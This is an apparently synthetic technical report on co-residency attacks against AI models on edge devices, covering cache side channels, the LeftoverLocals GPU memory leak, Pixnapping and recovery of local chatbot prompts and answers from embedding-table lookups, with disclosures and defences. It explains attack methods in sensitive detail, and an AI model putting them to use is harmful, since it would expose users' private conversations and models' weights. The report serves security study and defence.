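# Co-residency attacks on edge devices running AI models, and how isolation limits them

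## What it means to share a device, and why edge devices are exposed

An edge device is a computer that handles data close to where people produce it, without sending it to a data centre first. Examples include phones, laptops, the small computing modules inside cameras and vehicles, and the server in a clinic's back room. Many of them now run AI models, and almost all of them run other software at the same time. Two programs are co-resident when they run on the same physical hardware and do not trust each other. In a co-residency attack, one program uses the shared hardware to learn about the other or corrupt its work, without permission to access its memory.

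Suppose a laptop's owner runs a chatbot locally and asks it about a worrying blood test. Neither the question nor the answer crosses the network. A free note-taking app is also open on the laptop. It has no administrator rights, and the operating system prevents it from reading the chatbot's memory. But the two programs share a processor and memory chips, so each slightly changes how fast the other runs. The changes in the app's speed depend on what the chatbot is doing, and to some extent on what it is writing. Researchers call the app the attacker and the program that runs the model the victim.

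### What isolation covers and what it leaves shared

Process isolation stops the note-taking app from reading the chatbot's memory. The operating system gives each running program its own address space, a private map from the addresses the program uses to places in physical memory, and the processor checks every access against that map. If the app tries an address where the chatbot stores a line of the conversation, the app's map leads to a different place in memory or to none. Isolation protects the contents of memory, but it doesn't control how long an access takes, and programs still share much of the hardware.

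The caches matter most. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are smaller, faster memories close to its cores. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each core has its own first two levels of cache, L1 and L2, and all the cores share the last-level cache. Data already in a cache can be accessed quickly. Otherwise, the processor fetches it from main memory and keeps a copy, which pushes other data out of the cache. Many processors can also run two threads on one core at once, which is called simultaneous multithreading (SMT), and those threads share even the L1 cache.

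Both programs keep their data in the same memory chips, and their traffic passes through the same memory controller. Both may use the GPU, either at once or by time slicing, where programs take turns on the whole GPU. They also share the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which program runs on which core and when. The scheduler keeps running totals of how busy each core is, and any Linux program can normally read them. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) use such totals to time a model's work on an image. When one program slows another because both need the same resource, the effect is called contention.

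A side channel is an unintended signal of this sort, such as timing, that reveals what another program is doing. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) separates it from a covert channel by the role of the sender. In a side channel the sender is a victim who leaks without meaning to; in a covert channel sender and receiver are both malicious and cooperate. Researchers often demonstrate a covert channel first because it is easier, and it does prove that a signal can cross from one program to another. It does not prove that a victim going about its ordinary work sends anything useful. (The idea is older than the microprocessor. The same work traces side channels to the mid-1950s, when recordings of clicking cipher machines helped attackers break the cipher.)

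Sharing hardware can also let an attacker interfere with a model as well as observe it. Maurice (2025), in *Microarchitectural side channels*, distinguishes observing a computation's side effects from causing faults, which are hardware errors that get past software protections. A fault in the right place could change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour.

Device makers can use two boundaries stronger than process isolation. A hypervisor is software below the operating system that runs several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and controls their access to physical memory and devices. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that even the main operating system cannot read. Arm's TrustZone is the familiar example on phones. Both restrict which software can read memory, but whether they also stop timing signals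 depends on which caches and other hardware the two sides still share.

### How a cache can give text away

Two techniques recur throughout this research. The simpler is Flush+Reload, which works only on memory that both programs share. Suppose the chatbot and the note-taking app use the same software library, and the operating system has loaded one copy of its code for both. The attacker flushes a piece of that copy out of the cache, waits a moment, and then times how long it takes to access the piece again. The access is fast if the victim used the piece in the meantime, because that brought it back into the cache, and slow otherwise.

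Prime+Probe needs no shared memory, so it works more widely than Flush+Reload. A cache is divided into many small sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them. The attacker fills a set with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long that data takes to read. A slow read means the victim has used an address belonging to that set and pushed the attacker's data out. The technique is much less precise than Flush+Reload, because a very large number of addresses share each set and the attacker cannot tell which of them the victim used.

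A language model is a good target because of how it handles text. It works on tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Before the model runs, a component on the CPU called the tokenizer splits the user's prompt into tokens and looks up their numbers. The model takes this sequence of numbers and predicts the next one. The software appends that number to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. It also converts each new number back to text as the model produces it, by looking it up in a table.

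Weiss and colleagues point out that this table normally sits in the CPU's memory even when the model runs on a GPU. Different tokens occupy different places in the table, so looking them up touches different places in the cache, and the lookups happen in the same order as the words of the answer. An attacker who could see exactly which entry was looked up each time could read the answer as it was generated, but real attackers see far less detail. The L1 cache on a typical PC processor has 64 sets, and Llama 3, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each set would correspond to about 2,000 tokens if they were spread evenly.

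### What the attacker can do, and what it is after

In most of these studies, the attacker is an ordinary program. Weiss and colleagues assume a desktop app or editor plug-in without special privileges. It can run ordinary instructions, read a precise timer and load the same public libraries as the victim. It can also send its own prompts to the model without breaking in, because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests from any program on the same machine by default. Hadad and Guri also assume a program without root (administrator) access, running under the same user account as the victim. In one version of their attack, the program only measures how long the processor stays busy. In another, it reads hardware performance counters, the processor's built-in tallies of events such as cache misses, which many Linux systems leave accessible so that developers can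 tune their programs.

Neither attacker can read the victim's memory. Weiss and colleagues also rule out access to the model's internal state and GPU memory. Hadad and Guri assume their attacker cannot open the victim's input images or capture the screen, which is important later in this report.

An attacker of this kind may have one of three goals. The first is to obtain the user's data, meaning the prompt, the answer, or what an image shows. The second is to obtain the model's weights, or just to learn which model is running and how its makers built it. The third is to break the model's integrity so that it gives wrong answers.

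The victim and the likely attacker both depend on the attack's goal. Leaked conversations harm the laptop's owner, while stolen weights harm the company that trained the model, and the thief may well be the device's owner. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for running language models inside TrustZone, raises the risk of untrusted users on phones that are prone to jailbreaking, the removal of the maker's restrictions. Someone who fully controls the operating system can read an unprotected model directly from memory, without timing caches. A defence against that person has to hold even if the operating system is hostile, which is what TEEs are for, whereas a defence against the note-taking app can rely on the operating system but must deal with the caches. One product may do both, but protection against a hostile operating system is no evidence of protection against cache attacks.

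Co-residency attacks differ from attacks that require physical access to the device. In one physical attack, described in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured the electromagnetic emissions of a device running a language model and identified generated words from a list of 50 medical and privacy-related terms with 97.2% accuracy. This attack needs no software on the device, whereas a co-resident attacker has software there and may be working remotely.

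### Why edge devices are exposed

Co-residency first became a concern in the cloud, where strangers rent space on the same servers. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) divided the attack into placement (getting onto the same physical machine as the target) and extraction (getting information out). On Amazon's EC2 service, they found that a few dollars' worth of virtual machines could give a 40% chance of sharing a machine with a chosen target. Their extraction results were preliminary, and the information they obtained was coarse, such as the timing of bursts of activity.

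*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps of a co-residency attack in the cloud: study how the provider assigns jobs to machines, launch jobs accordingly, check whether any has landed beside the victim, and then attack. The paper calls this "a non-trivial process" and observes that most side-channel research starts at the last step. On a phone or laptop, the attacker can replace the earlier steps by persuading someone to install an app, since the app then runs on the same device as its target.

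This contrast has limits. Shao and colleagues did achieve co-location on Microsoft's Azure Functions, and *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found it "surprisingly simple and cheap" on three large clouds. But a cloud customer can avoid sharing by renting a whole server, while a laptop owner would have to buy a second laptop. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest whole server at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times the price of the same work on shared machines.

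Edge devices are also exposed because many of their chips have unified memory, one physical memory that serves the CPU, the GPU and any other accelerator. Hadad and Guri argue that moving a model to the accelerator does not hide it on such a chip, because the model's memory traffic still passes through shared parts. This is plausible, but they take the argument from earlier work, and their own measurements come from two desktop processors, an Intel Core i7-13700 and an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. How far the argument holds on a given phone chip depends on which caches the chip's GPU uses.

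An edge device also usually has just one accelerator. A data centre operator can give each customer a separate GPU, but on a laptop the browser, a game and the chatbot have to share one, perhaps with a small neural processor beside it. If nothing clears the GPU's memory between programs, data can remain there for the next program to read, which is how the LeftoverLocals flaw exposed model data.

Local models also tend to run for a long time. Loading the weights is slow, so Ollama and similar programs keep the model in memory between requests. Agents such as OpenClaw, which let a model manage files and messages on the user's behalf, stay active over long sessions and may hold passwords. Running for a long time helps an attacker because the memory layout, which software often randomises at start-up, then stays fixed. An attacker can send its own prompts, record which cache traces go with which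 words, and use that record on the owner's later conversations. Weiss and colleagues note that a restart forces the attacker to build a new record, but frequent restarts make a chatbot slow to respond.

Shared software makes the signals easier to find. Programs that use the same library normally share one copy of its code in memory, and many local AI products use tokenizer software from llama.cpp or Hugging Face. Programs share the model's own data less often, for instance when two of them map the same model file into memory or when the operating system merges identical pages. Weiss and colleagues class shared code as standard and shared model data as special. Monitoring shared model data gives an attacker finer detail but works on fewer machines.

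Updates also arrive unevenly. Pixnapping, an attack made public in October 2025, uses a GPU side channel to let one Android app read what other apps show on the screen. According to TechSpot's *Pixnapping attack lets malicious apps steal sensitive data from Android devices*, the researchers told Google that its first fix was insufficient, Google planned another for December, and the GPU makers were reportedly still declining to patch the underlying flaw. This is a single case and doesn't show how quickly devices in general receive fixes. Caches can be divided or randomised to defend against cache attacks, but Weiss and colleagues report that consumer systems generally do not enable these techniques. Turning off SMT would stop an attacker from sharing an L1 cache with the victim, but it would reduce performance by 25% to 35%.

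### Would an attacker on the device bother?

Someone who has already got a program onto the laptop could take screenshots, record keystrokes or copy the chat history, so timing the cache seems needlessly difficult.

Hadad and Guri consider the objection that a malicious app already on the device could take the user's data directly. They reply that modern operating systems separate address spaces and randomise memory, which prevents the app from reading another program's memory or intercepting its input, but often let it read low-level performance data. This is a fair reply for memory. For screens and files, it depends on the system, and Hadad and Guri state the restriction without testing it. Their attacker runs under the victim's own account. The objection mostly holds on a conventional desktop, because file permissions there follow the account and such a program can usually open the user's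 documents, including the image the user gave to the model and any chat log on the disk.

This argument is weaker where the system confines each app separately, as phones do, where the attacker is in a container or another person's account on a shared workstation, or where the chatbot saves nothing. Pixnapping is good evidence of this on phones, because Android does not let an ordinary app directly read another app's screen, so the side channel gives the attacker information the app could not otherwise get. The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) reports that any Android app can carry out the attack, even without special permissions, and that the researchers tested it on five Google and Samsung devices running Android versions 13 to 16. TechSpot adds that they recovered login codes from Google Authenticator in under 30 seconds. However, Pixnapping did not target an AI model. Hadad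 and Guri, like Weiss and colleagues, ran their experiments on Linux PCs, where the case for needing a side channel is weaker than on a phone.

The objection is even stronger for model theft. *TZ-LLM* cites earlier research in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected, and the rest encrypted the file but still let attackers take the decrypted weights from memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models from the app package often worked, while extraction through memory or side channels succeeded in test set-ups but frequently failed on real apps. A thief would therefore copy the file where possible. Side channels become useful when the file is out of reach, for example because it is inside a TEE or belongs to another customer on a shared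 server.

### Where the research has gone

The most systematic survey of this field, by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, shows how unevenly researchers have covered it. They describe it as a review of 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025, but their selection process yields 61 studies, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The other ten appear to be the earlier surveys they discuss separately. They sort each study by the kind of attack it carries out or defends against.

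| Kind of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (mostly inputs built to make the model err) | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical (mainly hardware side channels) | 2 | 3 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity | 2 | 3 |
| Availability (exhausting the device) | 1 | 0 |

About a quarter of the attack papers and 61% of the defence papers deal with model theft. The 61% comes from the counts (27 of 44), while the review gives the defence share as half in its abstract and around two thirds in its conclusion. No paper in the sample defends against adversarial inputs, the most common subject of the attack papers.

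Paper counts are a rough guide to risk. This sample leaves out a large literature on hardening models against adversarial inputs, although most of that work isn't specific to devices. The search also ended in December 2025, too early to include Hadad and Guri or Weiss and colleagues. Still, the imbalance fits the split between the parties these attacks harm. Most of the defence work protects the company that owns the model, often from the person holding the device. The review defines data-privacy attacks mainly as attacks on the data that trained the model, so the laptop's owner, whose live conversation is at stake, gets less attention than one would expect from the ten defence papers in that row.

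Only two of the attack papers use hardware side channels. One used Flush+Reload on edge devices to recover a model's architecture and the dimensions of its input images, which made copying the model up to 5.8 times as effective as a blind attempt. The other identified model architectures with 97.2% to 100% accuracy from the timing of operations on a mobile GPU, the Arm Mali-G52. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call physical attacks the most potent and reliable category. Two papers are weak evidence for that ranking, although the Mali result does come from edge-device hardware.

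### How likely such an attack is

Edge devices are most exposed when they run programs from different makers on the same chip. This can happen even on a device with one user. A phone may hold dozens of apps from developers its owner has never heard of, and an on-site server may run software from several suppliers for one factory. Other edge devices run almost no outside software. A camera module that runs only its manufacturer's code has no hostile program on it unless someone breaks in or tampers with an update. The typical embedded device is therefore a much less natural target than a cloud server shared by unrelated customers.

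Vendors rate the danger higher. Dell's *Secure Edge AI Before It Breaks* argues that because edge systems often share hardware between functions, co-residency attacks are "not just possible but likely". The article, written by the chief architect of Dell's edge-management product, describes no such attack, and the figures it gives around the claim don't measure them. It attributes 30% of intrusions into smaller businesses to edge devices, but these were firewalls, VPN appliances and remote-access systems, which sit at the edge of a network and seldom run AI models. Its statistic on breached AI systems is about missing access controls.

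As of December 2026, there is no known public report of a co-residency attack on an AI model outside a laboratory. Even Pixnapping, which has a working demonstration and was widely publicized, has no known victims. Expert Insights' *New “Pixnapping” Attack Can Steal 2FA Codes From Android Apps* reports that Google had seen no exploitation of the flaw and had found no malicious app on its store that used it. Google also noted that an attacker would need specific data about the target device. Criminals have easier methods, for the reasons above, so they may not be using co-residency attacks. Attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a program that only times its own memory accesses alters no files and need not leave anything in a log.

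Laboratory results from one device do not establish how exposed another is. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of how researchers test such attacks, finds that experimental conditions vary between studies and that hardware side channels are intrinsically difficult to reproduce. A high success rate on one Intel desktop is good evidence of a leak on that desktop, but researchers would need to test the attack separately on a phone with a different cache, a different scheduler and a dozen apps competing for its processor.

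## LeftoverLocals: one program reads what another left in GPU memory

LeftoverLocals is a flaw in many GPUs that lets one program read data another program has left in the GPU's local memory, a small, fast working area. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969 and used it in one program to copy the answers of a chatbot running in another on the same machine. The attacker reads the victim's data directly, whereas an attacker who recovers text through the processor cache has to infer it from timings.

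### Why the data stays behind

A GPU consists of many compute units, each with its own block of local memory. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) give a typical size of 16 to 64 KB per unit. The GPU's main memory is much larger but slower, so a program copies numbers it will use repeatedly into local memory, works on them there, and writes the result back to main memory.

An application sends the GPU a long series of short jobs, called kernels. Each layer of a neural network can be a separate job. GPUs generally finish one job before starting the next, which may belong to a different application but gets the same local memory. Programming standards don't guarantee that values in local memory will outlast a job, but the affected GPUs didn't erase them. A new job could therefore see the previous application's values by reading local memory before writing to it.

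This leak broke a rule in Vulkan, a widely used standard for programming GPUs, which requires GPU software to uphold any guarantees the operating system makes about keeping one program's memory hidden from another.

### Which devices leaked

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a test with two programs. A "writer" repeatedly fills local memory with a known number, such as 123. A "listener" repeatedly reads local memory it has not written to and looks for that number. If the listener reliably finds the number, the device is vulnerable. Neither program needs special privileges. The researchers built versions for PCs, Android and Apple devices, using whichever programming interface each GPU supported.

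| GPU maker | Devices tested | Interface | What the listener read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Metal | The writer's number |
| Qualcomm | Two Android phones (Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2) | Vulkan | The writer's number |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G (integrated graphics) | Vulkan, and OpenCL on the 7900 XT | The writer's number |
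| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Pixel 6, Pixel 7 | Vulkan | Other non-zero values |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Vulkan | Zeros |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Vulkan and OpenCL | Zeros |
| Intel | One NUC mini PC | Vulkan and OpenCL | Zeros |

These add up to 14 devices, although Sorensen and Khlaaf count 11 in their text. Five of the eight that leaked are phones, tablets or laptops, so we can tell that the basic flaw occurs on edge devices without extrapolating from data-centre hardware.

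The negative results are less certain. The Motorola phone's Imagination GPU returned only zeros, but Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Arm's engineers reviewed the stray values from Arm GPUs and concluded that the values did not come from another program, so that result depends partly on Arm's own assessment. NVIDIA also told the researchers that its devices were unaffected. Sorensen and Khlaaf guess that earlier studies of memory leaks on NVIDIA GPUs had already alerted the company to the problem.

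The attack was also more limited on phones because Trail of Bits could not get a listener to use the GPU in the background while another app was in the foreground. The leak worked when both apps were on screen side by side, or when the user switched quickly from the victim to the listener. A hidden app on a phone would therefore probably catch fragments rather than a whole conversation. PCs and shared Linux servers did not have this restriction, and the leak crossed between Docker containers, which administrators use to keep applications apart. That matters for an on-site server running software from several suppliers.

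Web pages could not carry out the attack. WebGPU, the interface that gives pages access to the GPU, sets local memory to zero before a page's code can read it.

### Rebuilding the chatbot's answer

The researchers ran the chatbot attack on a desktop PC with a Radeon RX 7900 XT. The victim ran WizardLM 7B, a public model with about seven billion weights, in llama.cpp. The attacker concentrated on the model's last layer.

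By that point, the earlier layers have reduced the conversation to a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, which represents what should come next. In slides for a talk, also called *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen (2024) gives the size of the last layer's weights as 32,001 by 4,096, or one row for each token the model can produce. The layer multiplies the two:

scores (32,001) = weights (32,001 × 4,096) × vector (4,096)

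Each token gets a score, and the software uses the scores to choose the next token. Anyone who has the weights and the vector can repeat the multiplication and find the token.

The weights contain about 131 million numbers, too many to steal through local memory, but the attacker can download them because the model is public. The vector is small, and the multiplication uses it once for every row, so efficient GPU code keeps all of it in local memory. The attacker copies the vector after the last layer has run, multiplies it by the weights to get one token of the answer, and repeats this for every token.

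The attacker also has to know which model the victim is running. Earlier layers leave pieces of their weights behind, about 2.5 MB per layer, or about 80 MB over the model's 33 layers. The attacker should be able to identify the model by comparing these pieces with public models. Sorensen and Khlaaf assume this is straightforward but don't report testing it. The attack as described would not work on a company's private model, because the attacker could not download the last layer.

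The researchers also changed the victim's software. Their version of llama.cpp kept partial results in local memory instead of the whole vector, so they replaced its multiplication code with their own, written in the style usually recommended to GPU programmers. They say a more complex calculation would work against the original code, but they didn't demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of writing GPU code exposes a chatbot's answers, but not that an attacker could have read the answers of an ordinary llama.cpp installation at the time.

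The copied text contained several kinds of error. A word appeared twice if the listener ran twice before the model produced another token, and was missing if the listener ran too late. Sometimes the listener mistook other data for the last layer's vector and produced a junk word. A slightly damaged vector tended to give a word with a related meaning. In the published example, "Facebook" appeared in place of another name. Sorensen and Khlaaf call the result more than sufficient to uncover the answer, but they give no error rate.

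### How much data leaks

The Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. A listener can copy at most that much in one invocation (one run of its GPU job). Trail of Bits puts the total leak at about 181 MB for each query to the 7B model. That is about 33 times 5.5 MB, and the model has 33 layers, so Trail of Bits appears to assume that the listener copies all of local memory once after each layer.

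Because the model runs once per token, 181 MB would cover a single token, and a long answer would expose far more. The attacker needs very little of it. At four bytes per number, the last layer's vector takes up 16 KB. (Sorensen and Khlaaf give 4 KB, which would allow one byte per number.)

Phone GPUs have much less local memory. Qualcomm's Adreno 740, for example, has 8 compute units. At 16 to 64 KB each, they would hold 128 to 512 KB per invocation, at most a tenth of the Radeon's total, or roughly 4 to 17 MB over 33 layers. An attacker would need longer to identify the model, but the vector could still just fit in one unit's local memory even at 16 KB. A small local memory therefore doesn't protect the answer by itself. Phones' restrictions on background apps protected it better. Trail of Bits reconstructed chatbot text only on the desktop Radeon, and its phone tests used the known number.

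### Disclosure and patches

Trail of Bits reported the flaw in September 2023 to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws between researchers and vendors. Vendors had 125 days to respond instead of the usual 90, after some of them asked for more time.

Imagination released a fix to its customers in December 2023. Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices, and Google added protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS on the day of publication. Apple first replied three days before publication, confirming that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. The researchers had retested older devices that week and found that the iPad Air appeared to be patched but the M2 MacBook Air still leaked data. Sorensen still listed the M2 as unpatched in the talk later in 2024.

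AMD took the longest to release fixes. Its security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists the first updates in May 2024, for data-centre hardware. Windows drivers for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card used in the chatbot attack, followed in June 2025. In July 2025, a year and a half after disclosure, AMD was still aiming to release Windows drivers for its RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega graphics that October. Those groups include two of the three AMD chips that Trail of Bits had tested.

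AMD's fix is an optional mode that an administrator has to enable after installing the driver, so a fully updated laptop can remain exposed.

### What clearing memory costs

The obvious fix is to erase local memory before another program can use it. NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already appear to do this, which suggests that it is practical.

AMD's mode also stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time. AMD expects this to cause most of the slowdown, by an amount that depends on how many programs would otherwise have run in parallel. It expects the clearing to slow things down less, but gives no figures for either. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the restriction applies to graphics as well as computation. On a laptop, the chatbot would have to take turns with the browser and any game. Between turns, the driver runs a short program that clears local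 memory and the registers, which hold the numbers a job is working on.

Administrators can also run the clearing program by hand, for instance whenever a user logs out. That protects one user of a shared PC from the next, but not a chatbot from a note-taking app open at the same time. Neither option fully defends against timing attacks, which also exploit caches.

The GPU must run a job and clear its local memory as one step that no other job can interrupt. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each computing job, but it did so in a separate job. Trail of Bits pointed out that a listener's job could be queued between the two and read the data before Mesa erased it.

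Application developers can add instructions that clear the memory at the end of each GPU job. This is hard because a compiler may remove instructions that seem to have no effect, and much of the relevant code is deep inside mathematical libraries that the developer did not write.

### Leftover data in other places

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes several similar leaks that came before LeftoverLocals, including an attack that recovered images from other programs and a flaw in Intel's integrated graphics that left registers and local memory uncleared.

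In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found leftover register data on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA. On a desktop NVIDIA RTX 2070, they recovered text from GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They targeted the start of the model, where it turns each token and its position into a vector. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million possible vectors, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate them and look for matches in the leaked data. They report no wrong or missing tokens, at 22.5 seconds per token.

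NVIDIA's GPUs therefore still left data behind, even though tests found no leak from their local memory. The register attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to alter compiled GPU code by hand. On a Samsung Galaxy A52 phone, the same researchers recovered up to 44.4% of one output from the first layer of a small image-recognition model after a single run. All three vendors reproduced the flaw and said they were working on fixes.

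Another leak, disclosed in February 2025, affected the GPU's main memory, which normally holds a model's weights and working data. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* attributes the leak to AMD's Linux drivers and credits Sorensen among those who reported it. The affected products include laptop processors and the Ryzen Embedded chips sold for industrial and other built-in computers, which received a fix in July 2025. This leak could expose much more data than one from local memory, although AMD describes no attack on an AI model. Later that year, Levine, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported more memory-isolation flaws in Apple and AMD GPUs in *SafeRace*.

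Testing for such leaks remains difficult. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents a set of test programs for tools that detect GPU memory errors. The set has no test for reading uncleared local memory, because its developers could not reliably establish what the correct result should be.

There is much less evidence about neural processors, the separate AI chips in many phones and laptops. The closest parallel here involves an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits that some embedded devices use to speed up AI. *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs* (2024) describes how researchers recovered data from the board's memory after an image-recognition program had finished. The data was still there because nothing cleared the memory automatically. The attack relied on the manufacturer's debugging tool, which a finished product may not include.

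Clearing the accelerator's memory does not remove any copies held elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique marker in each prompt to a local chatbot and searched the software's ordinary memory after the model had answered. The prompts were still there, even when a GPU had done the computation. Their attacker ran under the victim's own user account, which makes the attack easier than it would be from a confined phone app. Clearing this memory removed much of the leftover text but not all, because the software had made several copies while processing each request.

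## Recovering a local chatbot's text from the processor cache

Clearing a GPU's memory removes the data a program leaves behind, but not the traces the program makes in the processor's cache while it runs. Two research teams have used those traces to reconstruct conversations with local chatbots. In *I Know What You Said* (2025), Gao, Hu and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers by monitoring the step that feeds text into the model. Their attack works only if the attacker can share the model's file in memory. In September 2026, Weiss and colleagues avoided that requirement by monitoring the step that turns the model's output back into text, although the signal there is much weaker. Both teams tested PCs with Intel processors, and neither tested a phone.

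### How looking up a token reveals it

A language model calculates with numbers, so the software has to replace each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the model can use it. The model's file contains a table of embeddings with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If W is the table and t_i is the number of the i-th token in the text, that token's embedding is

E_i = W[t_i]

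To process token 5,000, the model reads only row 5,000 of its embedding table. This brings the row into the cache, so an attacker who finds it there can deduce that the model has just processed token 5,000. Most developers publish their tokenizers, which makes it easy to turn the number back into a word.

The leak occurs because the program reads only row t_i of the table. Mathematically, the step multiplies the whole table by a column of zeros with a single 1 in position t_i, which selects that row. Doing the full multiplication would reveal nothing about the token, because it would read every row each time, but programmers avoid it because almost all of that work is unnecessary.

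The model's answer goes through the same table, because the software feeds each new token back into the model.

To see these lookups with Flush+Reload, the attacker needs to share memory with the victim, and the usual way of loading a model makes this possible. Programs such as llama.cpp save time and memory by having the operating system map the model file into their address space instead of copying it into private memory. When a second program maps the same file, the operating system gives it the same physical memory. The attacker therefore only has to open the model file for reading and map it. The common file formats are public, so the attacker can calculate where each row starts.

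The attacker never sends the model a prompt and needs no special privileges. Gao and colleagues suggest that a criminal could hide the attack code in a useful app and publish it in an app store, since the code uses only permitted operations.

Recent Intel processors load data early when they predict a program will need it, and this prefetching nearly defeated the attack by accident. At first it put almost every row of the table in the cache, so the standard version of Flush+Reload recorded about 5.6 million false hits a second. Gao and colleagues then rewrote their program so that it no longer triggered the prefetching.

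### Putting the words in order

The model processes the whole prompt at once, so the rows for the prompt's tokens appear in the cache in a dense burst and in no useful order. It then generates the answer one token at a time. In one test, the Phi-3.5-mini model produced about 100 tokens a second, and the cache hits arrived at the same steady rate. The attacker can tell where the prompt ends when the burst changes to steady hits, and can work out the order of the answer's tokens from the order of those hits.

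The rhythm also helps the attacker correct mistakes. If real tokens arrive every 10 milliseconds, a gap of 20 milliseconds suggests that the attacker missed one, while a hit only 4 milliseconds after the last is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to fill gaps and delete false tokens using both the timing and the words. They made the training data from ordinary text by adding artificial timings and errors, so they needed no recordings from the victim's computer.

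Reconstructing the prompt is harder because the attacker recovers its tokens but not their order, and "Sam owes Priya money" and "Priya owes Sam money" contain the same tokens. A second language model arranged the tokens into a likely order, using the recovered answer as a guide because chatbots often repeat part of the question.

### How much of the conversation the attack recovered

The main tests ran on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 GPU. The victim was llama.cpp with its default settings, running five open models with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues gave the models prompts from five public collections and compared the reconstructed text with the real text.

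The average edit distance, which measures how many characters someone would have to change to correct the text, was 5.2% for answers and 17.3% for prompts. The researchers also measured similarity of meaning by converting both texts to vectors and comparing their directions. On this measure, called cosine similarity, answers scored 98.7% and prompts 98.0%. (The paper's abstract has these two scores the wrong way round, but its introduction and results table agree.)

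To decide what counted as a successful attack, the researchers showed 100 people a selection from 50 pairs of original and reconstructed sentences, with similarity scores from 50% to 100%. They voted on whether each reconstruction captured the private content of the original. Most thought so when the score was above 77%, so the researchers used that as the threshold. By this standard, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of answers and 99.9% of prompts.

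In a separate test, Gao and colleagues withheld the cache data for the prompt and asked their language model to guess the prompt from the recovered answer alone. Its guesses passed the threshold 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% with the cache data. The cache data made a bigger difference to the wording, cutting the edit distance from about 45% to 24%. Anyone who can read the answer can usually work out the topic of the question, so the prompt's cache traces mainly help the attacker recover its exact words, which could include a name or an account number.

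Long prompts were also much harder to reconstruct. The edit distance was 66% to 68% for one collection of prompts about 180 to 210 tokens long. Only about 3% of the test prompts came from this collection, so it barely affected the average. If someone pasted a long email into a chatbot, the attack would probably recover its topic and many of its words, but not a faithful copy.

### Why using a GPU often doesn't help

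Running the model on a GPU usually does not prevent an attack on the processor's cache. Most local chatbot software sends the heavy calculations to the GPU but leaves the embedding lookup on the CPU, because the lookup requires almost no calculation. The attacker can then monitor the lookup as before.

Gao and colleagues tried the attack on ten popular programs with their default settings, using only 20 samples. All ten, including Ollama and LM Studio, leaked text when the model ran on the CPU. All except Hugging Face's Transformers, which moved the lookup to the GPU, also leaked text when the model used the GPU.

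Weiss and colleagues disagree, writing that the embedding table stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, which would stop the leak. They report no test of this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the nine programs that leaked. But it isn't clear how much of each model fitted on the 12 GB card that Gao and colleagues used. The owner of a particular device would have to check where its software does the embedding lookup.

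The attack also worked on two other Intel desktop processors, on Windows 11, and from Linux running in a Docker container.

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) found the same leak in llama.cpp on an Intel server processor with an NVIDIA GPU. They monitored at most a few hundred tokens, because checking more takes longer and the model's other work soon pushes the rows out of the cache. In a single conversation, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in ordinary English text and 80% to 90% of an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. Keys of this kind contain only digits and the letters a to f, so the attacker has fewer likely tokens to monitor. To recover a complete key, they needed between 9 and 66 conversations containing it, depending on how many tokens they monitored.

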